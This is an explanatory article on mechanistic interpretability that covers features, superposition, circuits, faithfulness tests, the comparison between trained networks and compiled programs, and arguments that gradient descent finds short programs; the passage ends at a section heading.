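# Do neural networks contain readable algorithms? The comparison between circuits and functions in software

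## Neural networks, features and circuits

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function, a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a computer evaluates through a large number of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers decide how the steps fit together, but an automatic procedure sets the numbers used in them, adjusting those numbers on examples until the outputs are right. The finished network may label photographs or continue a text well even though nobody, including its makers, can explain how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by examining the numbers. Many of its researchers expect to recover small algorithms from a network, much as an engineer recovers source code from a compiled program. Others doubt that the algorithms are there, or that people could read them if they were.

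### Weights, activations and training

The basic units of a network, called neurons, are arranged in layers. In the simplest design, each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This cut-off at zero is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no constant turns the inputs 3 and 4 into 2, and the inputs 1 and 4 into 0. Without a cut-off like this, the layers would only multiply and add, and any stack of them would be equivalent to a single layer.

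Weights (or parameters) stay fixed once training ends. Activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes one input, change with every input.

Training usually starts from random weights. For each batch of examples, the computer calculates a loss, a number that grows with the gap between the network's outputs and the correct ones. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in its direction before the next batch. In plain training the loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that produce the same outputs in different ways have the same loss.

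### The transformer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. What happens to the vectors is easiest to follow in the terms of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every token position has a running total, the residual stream. Each layer takes the current total, computes something from it, and adds the result back. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

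$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(i)}$ is the stream after block $i$, and $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of the block's two halves, attention and MLP. Because blocks only add, whatever an early block contributes stays in the stream until a later one cancels it. A late layer can therefore use the output of a much earlier one directly, and a chain of computation may skip most of the layers in between.

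Attention heads move information from one token position to another. For each position, a head compares a "query" vector from that position with "key" vectors from every position up to that point to compute how strongly to draw on each. It then copies over a mixture of their "value" vectors in those proportions. To choose between "are" and "is" after "The parents", a model needs the information that the subject is plural; in a longer sentence, a head can copy that information from several words back. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time and contain neurons of the kind described above, often with a smoother cut-off than ReLU. After the last block, the transformer converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small, has 144 attention heads and twelve MLP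 layers, according to *MechRL* (2026).

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known early examples, from a neuron-by-neuron study of the image classifier InceptionV1. Some of its neurons become active when a curve of a particular orientation appears. When the researchers rotated an image, one such neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation became active. They also set weights by hand, following their account of how the network detects curves, and the result behaved much like the original.

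Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions, which are fixed combinations of a layer's neurons, with a single neuron as the simplest case. Most later work keeps this assumption, but some features don't fit it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent. Most of the field's methods aim to find features, but the field has no agreed formal definition of a feature, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes.

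Many neurons respond to more than one feature. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. In their smallest case, two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, must pass through one neuron. This neuron has no cut-off of its own, and its activation is $h = x_1 - x_2$. The network recovers the first feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second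 as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Shared neuron $h$ | Recovered $x_1$ | Recovered $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly as long as the two features never occur together, but loses both when they do. If each occurs independently in one input in a hundred, they occur together in one in ten thousand. A neuron reserved for the first feature would miss the second far more often, in one input in a hundred. In the experiments, superposition appeared when features were rare but not when they were common, and networks without the cut-off never gained from superposition.

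That settles the matter for toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much would apply to real ones. Sharkey and colleagues still list as an open question whether superposition accurately describes large networks or is only a convenient description.

### Circuits

A circuit is a subgraph of a network, made of features or components and the weighted connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to describe in full. The team, at OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. One task was to close a string with the same mark, a single or double quote, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections.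 An early MLP layer contains one neuron that is active on any opening quote and another that is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it makes the model more likely to predict the matching mark.

Ordinary networks do not divide so neatly into small circuits. At equal loss, the circuits that Gao and colleagues extracted from normally trained models were about sixteen times larger. The size of a circuit also depends on what the researcher chooses to count as a node. *MechRL* uses whole attention heads and MLP layers, while Gao and colleagues use single neurons and channels. In *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models with seven or eight billion parameters handle gender, a circuit of 10,000 connections counts as small because it is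 under 1% of the total.

### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

Researchers test a proposed circuit by interfering with the network. Ablation removes an activation by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Patching replaces it with the activation from another input. Bereska and Gavves illustrate patching with landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on a text about the Colosseum, for which it predicts "Rome", and stores the activations. The experimenter then runs it on a text about the Eiffel Tower, for which it predicts "Paris", and repeats this second run with one component's activation replaced by the one stored from the first. If the prediction changes to "Rome", that component carries information about the location.

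Putting a working activation into a failing run shows what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a wrong activation into a working run shows what is necessary for it. The two tests can give different results. If two attention heads each supply the answer independently, removing either one changes nothing, so an experimenter who removed only one head at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

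Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces what the original network does. To measure it, researchers keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and compare. Arora and colleagues use

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is some measure of the behaviour, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ the model with every node ablated. (They average over a set of inputs first.) Let $m$ be the score for "are" minus the score for "is" after "The parents". If that gap were 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with the circuit alone, faithfulness would be 0.9. A companion measure, completeness, applies the same formula to the model *without* the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. On four kinds of sentences that test agreement between subject and verb, Arora and colleagues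 came close to both with about 200 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. Polysemantic neurons may therefore be less of an obstacle than many had assumed, at least for a task this simple.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scores higher than all of its random sets, so luck does not explain the high scores. But where a circuit ends depends on the score required. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), the faithfulness of circuits from an ordinarily fine-tuned model levels off after 85 to 90%, and the last few points require a much larger circuit. A circuit can also score well on a task it was not proposed for. In *GKnow*, the circuit for predicting gender from stereotypes is more faithful on a pronoun task than the circuit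 that the same method found for that task. Two different circuits can also both pass on the same task, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines as circuit non-uniqueness.

A more demanding test is to predict something new. Olah and colleagues held that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Gao and colleagues tested a similar prediction about inputs. Another of their circuits determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a high average indicates a list within a list. Because the average shrinks as the text gets longer, the researchers expected long nested lists to cause errors. They found these errors in the extracted circuit, the complete model and normally trained models of similar ability. Faithfulness scores on the original short lists could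 not have revealed this problem.

### Same answers, different procedures

That last test relies on the distinction between a mathematical function and an algorithm. A function specifies only which output belongs to which input. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing a function, and different algorithms can compute the same function.

A pupil could add two numbers from 0 to 99 by looking up the answer in a table of all 10,000 pairs and their sums, or by using the schoolbook method, which needs only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. To add 47 and 38 by the schoolbook method, the pupil adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. Both methods give the same answers for all 10,000 pairs, so testing the pupil on those pairs cannot show which method the pupil uses. The methods differ on 147 + 38, where the table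 has no entry but carrying still works.

Looking up an answer is also a procedure in a weak sense, but a lookup table, unlike an algorithm, has no answer for inputs outside its list. Heuristics fall between the two. They are rules that give the right answer on some inputs without computing the general solution. For example, a pupil who adds each column but forgets to carry still gets 5,500 of the 10,000 sums right.

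An experimenter who cannot test new inputs can still look inside the calculation. The carrying method has an intermediate quantity, the carry, which the experimenter can patch. The sum 42 + 31 produces a carry of 0, and putting that 0 into the calculation of 47 + 38 lowers the answer from 85 to 75. The table contains no carry to replace. Interpretability researchers look for this kind of evidence in networks, but they don't know in advance where the carry is, or whether there is one. Faithfulness alone does not provide this evidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats faithfulness as a comparison of input-output functions and the algorithm as a separate level of description. It points out that a circuit can match the full model on one input while computing a vastly different function on others.

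### Three separate claims

Calling a trained network a collection of readable algorithms implies three claims: the network runs an algorithm, the algorithm divides into parts, and people can read the parts. The first claim is trivial if any sequence of multiplications counts as an algorithm, since every network performs one. It becomes substantive when "algorithm" means a procedure that covers more cases than the training data did. A network that had merely stored the 10,000 sums would answer them all correctly without having such a procedure.

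A network could run an algorithm that has no useful parts. For example, a procedure could keep ten numbers and, in every round, replace each one with a different mixture of all ten. The rule is short and works for any starting values. But a change to any one number spreads to the other nine in the next round, and no group of numbers does a job that could be named or tested separately. The rounds can be listed, but each applies the same rule to all ten numbers. Such a procedure has very low modularity, which is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact strongly inside and weakly with one another.

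The parts of a network can also work without being legible to people. A small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, did it with a Fourier transform, a way of turning numbers into waves, and Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this only in retrospect. Other parts may stay unreadable. Changes to an image too slight for people to see can alter a classifier's answer, and on one interpretation that Bereska and Gavves report, this is because the classifier uses features that are informative for its task but mean nothing to a human viewer. Even successful interpretation takes labour. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time for each circuit they interpreted by hand, although the models were trained to be legible and the three tasks were picked because their circuits looked simple.

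## The comparison between a trained network and a compiled program

Programmers write source code with named variables and comments that explain what each piece is for. A compiler translates the code into a binary, a file of numbers that a processor can execute, and usually drops the names and comments. Reverse engineers start from the binary, work out what the program does and how, and write it down in a form that other people can follow.

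In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah describes mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse engineer neural networks, "similar to how one might reverse engineer a compiled binary ...". He calls this "quite a deep analogy". He argues that confusing questions about networks often become clear when one first asks them about an ordinary program, and that many of the answers plausibly carry over.

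### How the comparison developed

In 2015 Olah wrote a blog post relating how engineers assemble neural networks to types and functional programming, a style of programming that builds programs by composing mathematical functions. A layer accepts one kind of data and returns another, so the representations passing between layers resemble a program's types, its labels for kinds of data. Edge's essay *Differentiable Programming* makes a stronger claim. It says that when engineers use the same weights in several places in a network, as they often do, they are literally reusing a software function, a named piece of a program with inputs, a body and an output.

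In *Software 2.0* (2017), Andrej Karpathy, who then ran AI at the car maker Tesla, compared training a network to compiling a program. In ordinary software, people write the instructions. To make a network, they choose a dataset that defines the behaviour they want and an architecture that leaves the weights open, and a computer searches for weights that work. Karpathy counts the dataset and the architecture as the source code, and training "compiles the dataset into the binary", which is the finished network. The comparison describes how a network is made and leaves open whether anyone could read the result.

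Reading algorithms from networks became the topic in 2020. *Zoom In* mostly compares its work with early microscopy, but its central claim is that people can read algorithms off the weights. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a talk that year, Olah asked whether people can reverse engineer a network. He showed a list of imaginary code: `is_line = ???`, `is_dog = ???`, `is_car = ???`. Someone who has identified a network's neurons but not its weights has a list of variables like this one and doesn't know how the program computes them.

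### What corresponds to what

Olah's 2022 essay sets the two sides next to each other:

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state, or memory | Layer representation, or activations |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron, or feature direction |

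Reverse engineers and interpretability researchers both have a complete object that runs, and they can read any number in it, change it and run the object again. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with neuroscience, where careful investigation is much harder. But a reverse engineer knows that somebody wrote a tidier version of the binary as source code, whereas nobody wrote the algorithm in a network. Karpathy describes the dataset and the architecture as the network's source code, but the developers already have these, and they do not explain how the network gets its answers. Olah hopes to find a description that nobody has written yet. Whether one exists depends on what kind of solution training produces.

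A compiled binary and a network's parameters are both long lists of numbers that stay fixed during a run and contain everything that distinguishes one program from another on the same machine. The individual numbers are less alike. A processor's manual gives each instruction a meaning, such as "add" or "jump to this address if the result is zero". A weight only multiplies, and the purpose of the multiplication depends on the neurons at its two ends. A single run of a binary may skip most of its instructions, but every weight in a plain network takes part in every run. Changing one bit of an instruction can turn it into a different instruction. A slight change to a weight usually changes the output slightly, and gradient descent depends on this. Karpathy describes training as a search restricted to a continuous region of the space of possible programs.

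A virtual machine is a program that executes other programs' instructions. An architecture does a similar job for weights, because it fixes which numbers the computer multiplies and adds, and in what order. Weights make sense only with the right architecture. For example, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes how moving InceptionV1 from one programming framework to another introduced small differences in a step that rescales activations. Those differences significantly changed the model's behaviour.

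A virtual machine can run any program written in its instruction set, though, and the program determines how long the run lasts. InceptionV1 performs the same operations in the same order on every image, whatever its weights are. Its architecture also includes things a programmer would normally put in the program. Before training began, engineers made it a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, much as a program might call one function in a loop.

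With large language models, it is not obvious where the weights belong in Olah's table. In *Karpathy*, Trencseni (2025) summarises a talk in which Karpathy described such a model as a new kind of computer and the prompt, the text a user types, as its source code. If so, the trained weights are part of the machine. This doesn't contradict Olah's table, since a virtual machine is itself a program that somebody could reverse engineer, but it means a complete account of the weights might leave out much of what a particular prompt makes the model do.

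Activations resemble memory in that they hold intermediate results and change with every input. But memory keeps a value exactly until an instruction overwrites it, while activations vary in strength, and later layers often have to work with weak or mixed signals. In an image classifier like InceptionV1, activations also pass forward from layer to layer instead of staying in place for later use. A transformer's residual stream is more like memory, since every block reads from it and adds to it.

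The last pair, variables and features, matters most to Olah. A statement such as `y = x + 5` is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are. A reverse engineer has to work out which parts of memory make up one variable and then what that variable represents, and an interpretability researcher has to do the same for activations. But a programmer chose the boundaries of each variable when writing the program, and nothing comparable sets the boundaries of a feature.

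Olah says "feature" is surprisingly hard to define. Defining it as a property that people can articulate excludes any that people don't understand. Counting every mathematical function of the input would make "car or cat" as much a feature as "car", although "car or cat" looks like an arbitrary mixture. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation divides, or as the things that would ideally each have a dedicated neuron if the network had enough neurons. Both definitions allow for features that no person has a word for, but neither gives researchers a way to test whether a particular direction is a feature.

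### Why read the weights

Olah's main argument concerns the number of possible inputs. InceptionV1 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image consists of 150,528 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Nobody can learn what the network does by trying all of these inputs, or even a useful fraction of them. The volume of a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, which is known as the curse of dimensionality. People usually describe it as an obstacle to learning, and Olah points out that it is also an obstacle to interpretation.

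One reply is that nearly all of those images are noise, so researchers only need to understand how the network behaves on realistic ones. Olah was once invested in this approach but gave it up because realistic images still vary in too many ways. In any photograph, almost any object could be entering the frame from any side. Researchers can also avoid the problem by studying toy networks with only a few inputs, or by studying a large network's behaviour near one input. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the answer, take the second approach and don't explain how the network behaves on inputs unlike that one.

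Programmers face the same difficulty but can still understand their programs. No one could test an addition program on all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, but a person who reads the code and recognises the schoolbook method of carrying knows what it does with every pair. The code is a finite description of the program's behaviour across this enormous number of inputs. A network's parameters are also a finite description of its behaviour, so Olah concludes that the way to understand the network is to read them. He grants that the largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, but replies that compiled operating systems are also very large and people can often understand them eventually.

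The argument gives a good reason to try reading a network's weights, but it doesn't establish that the attempt will succeed, because a finite description can still be unhelpful. A lookup table is finite, but reading one takes as long as going through every input it covers. Reading weights saves effort only if the network has regularities that let a person describe many cases at once, as the rule for carrying does for addition. Operating systems are also a favourable example, since people wrote them in pieces that other people could understand. Olah himself writes conditionally that the parameters describe the network "if we can somehow understand them".

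Weights are also hard to interpret because the meaning of each one depends on the activations it connects, and a layer's activations have too many possible combinations to survey. In a few networks, such as transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers, researchers can avoid this problem by describing every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, as programmers can with some simple functions. Most networks cannot be described this way. Programmers make sense of memory, which also has far too many possible states, by treating it as separate variables. Olah infers that interpretability likewise requires some way of dividing activations into parts that people can understand one at a time, and he suggests that finding those parts is arguably the central task of the field.

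### Variables before modules

Olah thinks modularity helps make a network understandable, but he ranks it below variables. Many people would have expected modularity to be the central issue, because it often decides whether everyday code is easy to follow, and breaking a network into small chunks sounds like the obvious way to make it manageable. A program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but Olah calls a program whose memory does not divide into variables with coherent meanings "terrifying".

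A small example makes the ranking plausible. Suppose a program multiplies a price of 30 by a quantity of 4. If one memory cell holds the price and another the quantity, the multiplication is easy to recognise, even among a thousand lines of unrelated code. If instead the cells hold the sum of the two numbers, 34, and their difference, 26, the program can still find the total, as (34² − 26²) / 4 = 120, and the same formula works for any price and quantity. But neither cell holds a number that a shopkeeper would have a name for. Splitting the program into short software functions would not help, because the functions would still pass sums and differences to one another.

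Half the sum of the two cells is the price, and half their difference is the quantity. Written in those terms, the strange formula is a multiplication. Feature directions are combinations of this kind, but interpretability researchers have to find them across thousands of neurons and without knowing in advance what they represent. Olah argues that if researchers find them, they also get an extreme form of modularity, in which each weight connects one understandable feature to another and people can consider it on its own.

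Olah points out that computers tend to keep one thing in each byte, instead of scattering its bits around, because processors have instructions that work efficiently on whole bytes. Similar reasoning may apply to networks. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its cut-off affects only one feature if the neuron carries just that feature, but distorts several together if the neuron carries a mixture. This creates some pressure for features to line up with neurons. Olah calls this property of a layer a privileged basis, meaning that its individual neurons are more natural units than arbitrary combinations of them.

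A neuron tends to represent one feature, but polysemantic neurons represent several. Olah likens them to a strange memory layout, which makes a program much harder, but not impossible, to reverse engineer. Compilers save space in a way similar to superposition. If a program never needs two variables at the same time, a compiler may keep both in the same register, a small storage slot inside the processor. A reverse engineer who assumed that each register had only one meaning would then misread the program.

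A compiler can store two variables in the same register because it makes sure their uses never overlap. In a network in superposition, features that share a neuron can be active at the same time, and the network makes errors when they are. A careful reader can also tell from the surrounding instructions which variable a register holds at a given point, but a weight leaving a polysemantic neuron multiplies the activation by the same amount whatever caused it.

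### A curve detector as a software function

The most thoroughly studied case is InceptionV1. In mixed3b, one of its early layers, ten neurons respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Each neuron can be treated as a software function with inputs, a body, an output and callers (the parts of the program that use it).

The inputs are the activations of simpler detectors in earlier layers, mainly for lines and for rougher curves. The body is the set of weights that connects them to the neuron. If only the rougher curve detectors are included, it amounts to

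$$\text{curve}_\theta(p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(b_\theta + \sum_{\phi}\sum_{d} w_{\theta\phi}(d)\,\text{early}_\phi(p+d)\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is the orientation of the detector, $p$ a position in the image, $\phi$ the orientation of an earlier detector, and $b_\theta$ a constant. The offset $d$ runs over the 25 cells of a five-by-five grid centred on $p$.

The arrangement of the weights in the grid makes this readable. When $\phi$ is close to $\theta$, Olah and colleagues found strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. When $\phi$ is the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. The neuron therefore becomes active when pieces of curve with roughly the right orientation lie along the right arc, and pieces with the opposite orientation suppress it. The formula slightly simplifies the real network. InceptionV1 carries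 out this step in two stages with a cut-off between them, and the five-by-five grids come from multiplying the stages together and ignoring the cut-off.

A curve detector outputs one number for each position, and that number is zero at about nine positions in ten. Its callers are later neurons that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. Olah and colleagues call these "client" features and found that they use the curve detectors as expected, which is further evidence that the detectors detect curves.

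A software function runs only when other code calls it, whereas a curve detector runs at every position in every image, whether or not a later layer uses the result. A programmer would probably also write one function and pass it the orientation as an input. InceptionV1 instead has separate neurons for different orientations, and their weights are approximately rotated copies of one another. Training produced these copies, but engineers imposed the reuse across positions. The copies make the detectors easier for people to understand, because an explanation of one more or less applies to the rest.

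To test how well the name "curve detector" fits, Cammarata, the lead researcher, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. The images that produced strong responses reliably contained curves, but strong responses are rare. When *Curve Detectors* weights the images by how much they contribute to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of that output. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and labelling mistakes, and they did find faint curves in many images that Cammarata had classed as having none.

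So the name is well supported for strong activations and less certain for weak ones. It also hides a weakness, since changes to a drawn curve that are barely noticeable to a person can move the activation by several standard deviations.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) put their understanding to a harder test by building the curve detectors themselves. This was like a clean-room reimplementation, in which software developers rebuild a program from a description of what it does, without copying its code. The researchers wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, around 50,000 parameters in total, without using the trained values. The activations of these handwritten neurons approximated those of the originals on drawn curves of various radii and orientations.

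Writing the weights by hand gives better evidence than a high faithfulness score for a circuit cut out of the network. The researchers needed an explanation of the algorithm to write the weights, and the weights would have failed if that explanation had been badly wrong. But the explanation is incomplete. The handwritten detectors performed less well when colour and texture changed, so the original must contain mechanisms that the rebuilt version lacks. *Zoom In* also mentions many smaller weights in the circuit whose role its researchers did not understand.

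### Dogs and cars

Curve detection takes place early in the network, where the features are simple. A circuit for detecting dogs' heads spans four layers. Over three of them, one group of neurons responds to heads facing left, a mirror-image group responds to heads facing right, and each group inhibits the other. A later neuron responds to heads facing either way, roughly as if a program contained the line `dog_head = left_head or right_head`. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

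The researchers had not expected gradient descent to find a solution that separates left-facing heads from right-facing ones. A neuron that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been a simpler way to recognise dogs from both sides. When the researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right, which supports their interpretation. The one line of code is still incomplete, since parts of a head can also influence the final neurons by more direct routes that skip the separation into left and right.

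Olah and colleagues found the main obstacle to reading a network this way when they studied how InceptionV1 represents cars. A neuron in the middle of the network responds to cars by detecting windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. In program terms, the network has computed a clean variable, `is_car`. The next layer has no car neuron and spreads the feature over several neurons that respond mostly to dogs, as though a program had calculated `is_car` and then added a little of it to each of its dog variables. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so confusion between the two cannot explain the mixture. The researchers called it superposition and proposed that it saves neurons. It also makes the weights harder to read, because every weight leaving those neurons now applies to both cars and dogs.

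Even the curve family was incomplete when researchers looked only at single neurons. The ten detectors leave gaps at certain orientations, which *Curve Detectors* partly explained by pointing to other neurons that each respond to two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied a sparse autoencoder to the same layers. This is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Some of these directions were additional curve detectors that filled in gaps, and the method also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. This supports Olah's view that the variables need not coincide with the neurons, and it means that even a careful inventory of neurons can miss variables.

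### How hard the reading should be

Olah expects understanding a network to be no easier than recovering the design of a large, complex program from its binary, and he warns against expecting short explanations or a procedure that anyone could follow mechanically. His team's work on InceptionV1 supports the warning. By 2020 the team estimated that it understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of around 80% in the early layers. Studying the ten curve neurons had taken months, although the researchers had planned for a week and had understood the basics at first glance. Olah told his audience that year that no one fully understood any non-trivial network.

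The comparison also doesn't require different networks to contain the same circuits. Olah and colleagues suspected that they often do, but wrote that circuits research could survive if they were wrong. The comparison does require variables of some kind, and Olah acknowledged in the 2020 talk that a network may lack them. Some models trained to play Atari games seemed to have few features that corresponded to anything meaningful, unlike typical image classifiers, and he listed when and why such features form as an open question.

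## Why training might find short algorithms

If a trained network contains an algorithm, training must have found it, because nobody wrote it. Furman (2026) makes the fullest argument that training does find algorithms in *Deep learning as program synthesis*. He hypothesizes that networks learn well because gradient descent amounts to a search for simple programs, built from small parts, that explain the training data. He doesn't claim the idea as his own, and he thinks many researchers at the leading AI companies hold some version of it. He describes his essay as a snapshot of unfinished research.

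Furman compares a network's architecture to an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic blocks that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. Every configuration uses the same number of bits, but some of the circuits are far simpler than others. Furman expects training to configure the weights into a simple circuit, a stronger claim than the trivial one that a computer can run a network.

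His model of ideal learning is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s. A Solomonoff learner considers every possible program, discards those that contradict the data, and gives each remaining program $p$ a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length $\ell(p)$:

$$w(p) \propto 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Suppose the data are 010101. A 20-bit program repeats "01" forever, and a 35-bit program prints 010101 and then only ones. The shorter program gets 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight of the longer one, so the learner strongly favors 0 as the next digit. But length depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-letter command for the second sequence, the second program would be shorter.

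No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and even approximations to it take exponential time. Furman proposes that gradient descent reaches similar solutions by a different, much faster route. A commenter with a doctorate in program synthesis objected to Furman's use of that term, which already refers to a field in which computers generate programs from specifications, often by trying candidates one after another. Furman kept the term because he expects gradient descent to build a program up gradually.

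### Room for a program but not for a table

A network with a single layer of neurons between input and output can approximate any continuous function, given enough neurons. But "enough" can be an impossible number. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that any method that fits smooth functions by continuously adjusting $n$ parameters needs at least

$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^{-d/r}$$

of them, where $d$ is the number of inputs, $r$ measures how smooth the functions are, and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed. Leaving out the constant factor, with $r = 2$ and an error of 0.1, a function of 10 inputs needs 100,000 parameters and a function of 20 inputs needs 10 billion. For the 150,528 inputs of InceptionV1, the number of parameters would have more than 75,000 digits. The real network has a few million.

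The bound covers arbitrary smooth functions, so the functions that networks learn in practice must belong to a much smaller class. Furman suggests this is the class of functions with efficient programs.

Parity shows how much a program can save. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A lookup table for 20 bits has 1,048,576 rows. A circuit needs only 19 XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two ReLU neurons are enough to make a gate:

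$$a \text{ XOR } b = \text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

A network of 40 neurons in five layers replaces the million rows if the gates form a tree that combines the bits in pairs and then combines the results.

The same construction works for circuits in general. If a circuit of logic gates has a size that grows only as a fixed power of the number of inputs, then so does the size of a network that imitates it. (A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, as a commenter reminded Furman, so the counterpart of a program is really a rule that supplies a circuit for each length.)

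Tomaso Poggio and his colleagues call the relevant property compositional sparsity. A function of $d$ inputs has it if it is a composition of simpler functions, each of which depends on at most a small constant number of variables, and if the number of these pieces grows no faster than some fixed power of $d$. Parity qualifies, with 19 pieces of two variables each. *Position* (2025) argues that any theory of deep learning must include this property, and proves a conjecture of Poggio and Fraser that every efficiently computable function has it, by translating the computation into logic gates. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) gives bounds on how well deep networks can approximate and learn such functions when the overall size of the weights is limited. These bounds avoid the curse of dimensionality.

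The theorem is of limited use for interpretability because it covers every efficient program, including those nobody could follow. The gates in the translation also need not correspond to steps a person would recognise.

Other results explain why depth helps. Two ReLU neurons can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of an interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. Each additional layer applies this function to the previous layer's output, which doubles the number of straight segments in the graph. After 20 layers, with 40 neurons in all, the graph is a sawtooth with 1,048,576 segments. In a network with only one layer of neurons, each neuron adds at most one bend, so the same graph needs 1,048,575 neurons. Furman notes that the functions for which depth saves this many neurons tend to be ones that a program would compute step by step. He admits that many of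 them are mathematical constructions too specific to reveal much about realistic tasks.

### Short programs that gradient descent misses

These results concern which weights exist, but gradient descent still has to find them. It often fails to do so for parity, even though the program that computes parity is short.

Parity is hard to learn by training because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has worked out the parity of 19 of 20 bits is still right on exactly half of all inputs, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. Training moves by small improvements, so it has almost nothing to follow. The task is easier when only a few of the bits matter. According to a commenter on Furman's essay, a simple network can pick out $k$ relevant bits among $n$ in roughly $n^k$ steps, which is close to the theoretical limit. With 100 bits, that is a million steps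 for three relevant bits and a trillion for six.

The same commenter recalled, without being able to find the paper, an experiment in which a network had to solve several simple image problems and combine the answers with XOR. Learning stalled at about four problems. When training also rewarded correct answers to the separate problems, the network could handle up to 20. If the recollection is accurate, the network was already large enough to hold the program and lacked only a training signal for the intermediate steps.

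Furman himself gives an even clearer counterexample. Cryptographers write short programs, called pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient procedure can distinguish from random ones. If gradient descent could learn such a function in a reasonable time, it would break the cryptography that relies on that function. A Solomonoff learner would find the program because it has unlimited time. So at most, training finds short programs that fit the data and that it can reach through a series of small improvements. Nobody has a general description of which programs those are.

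### Memorising random labels

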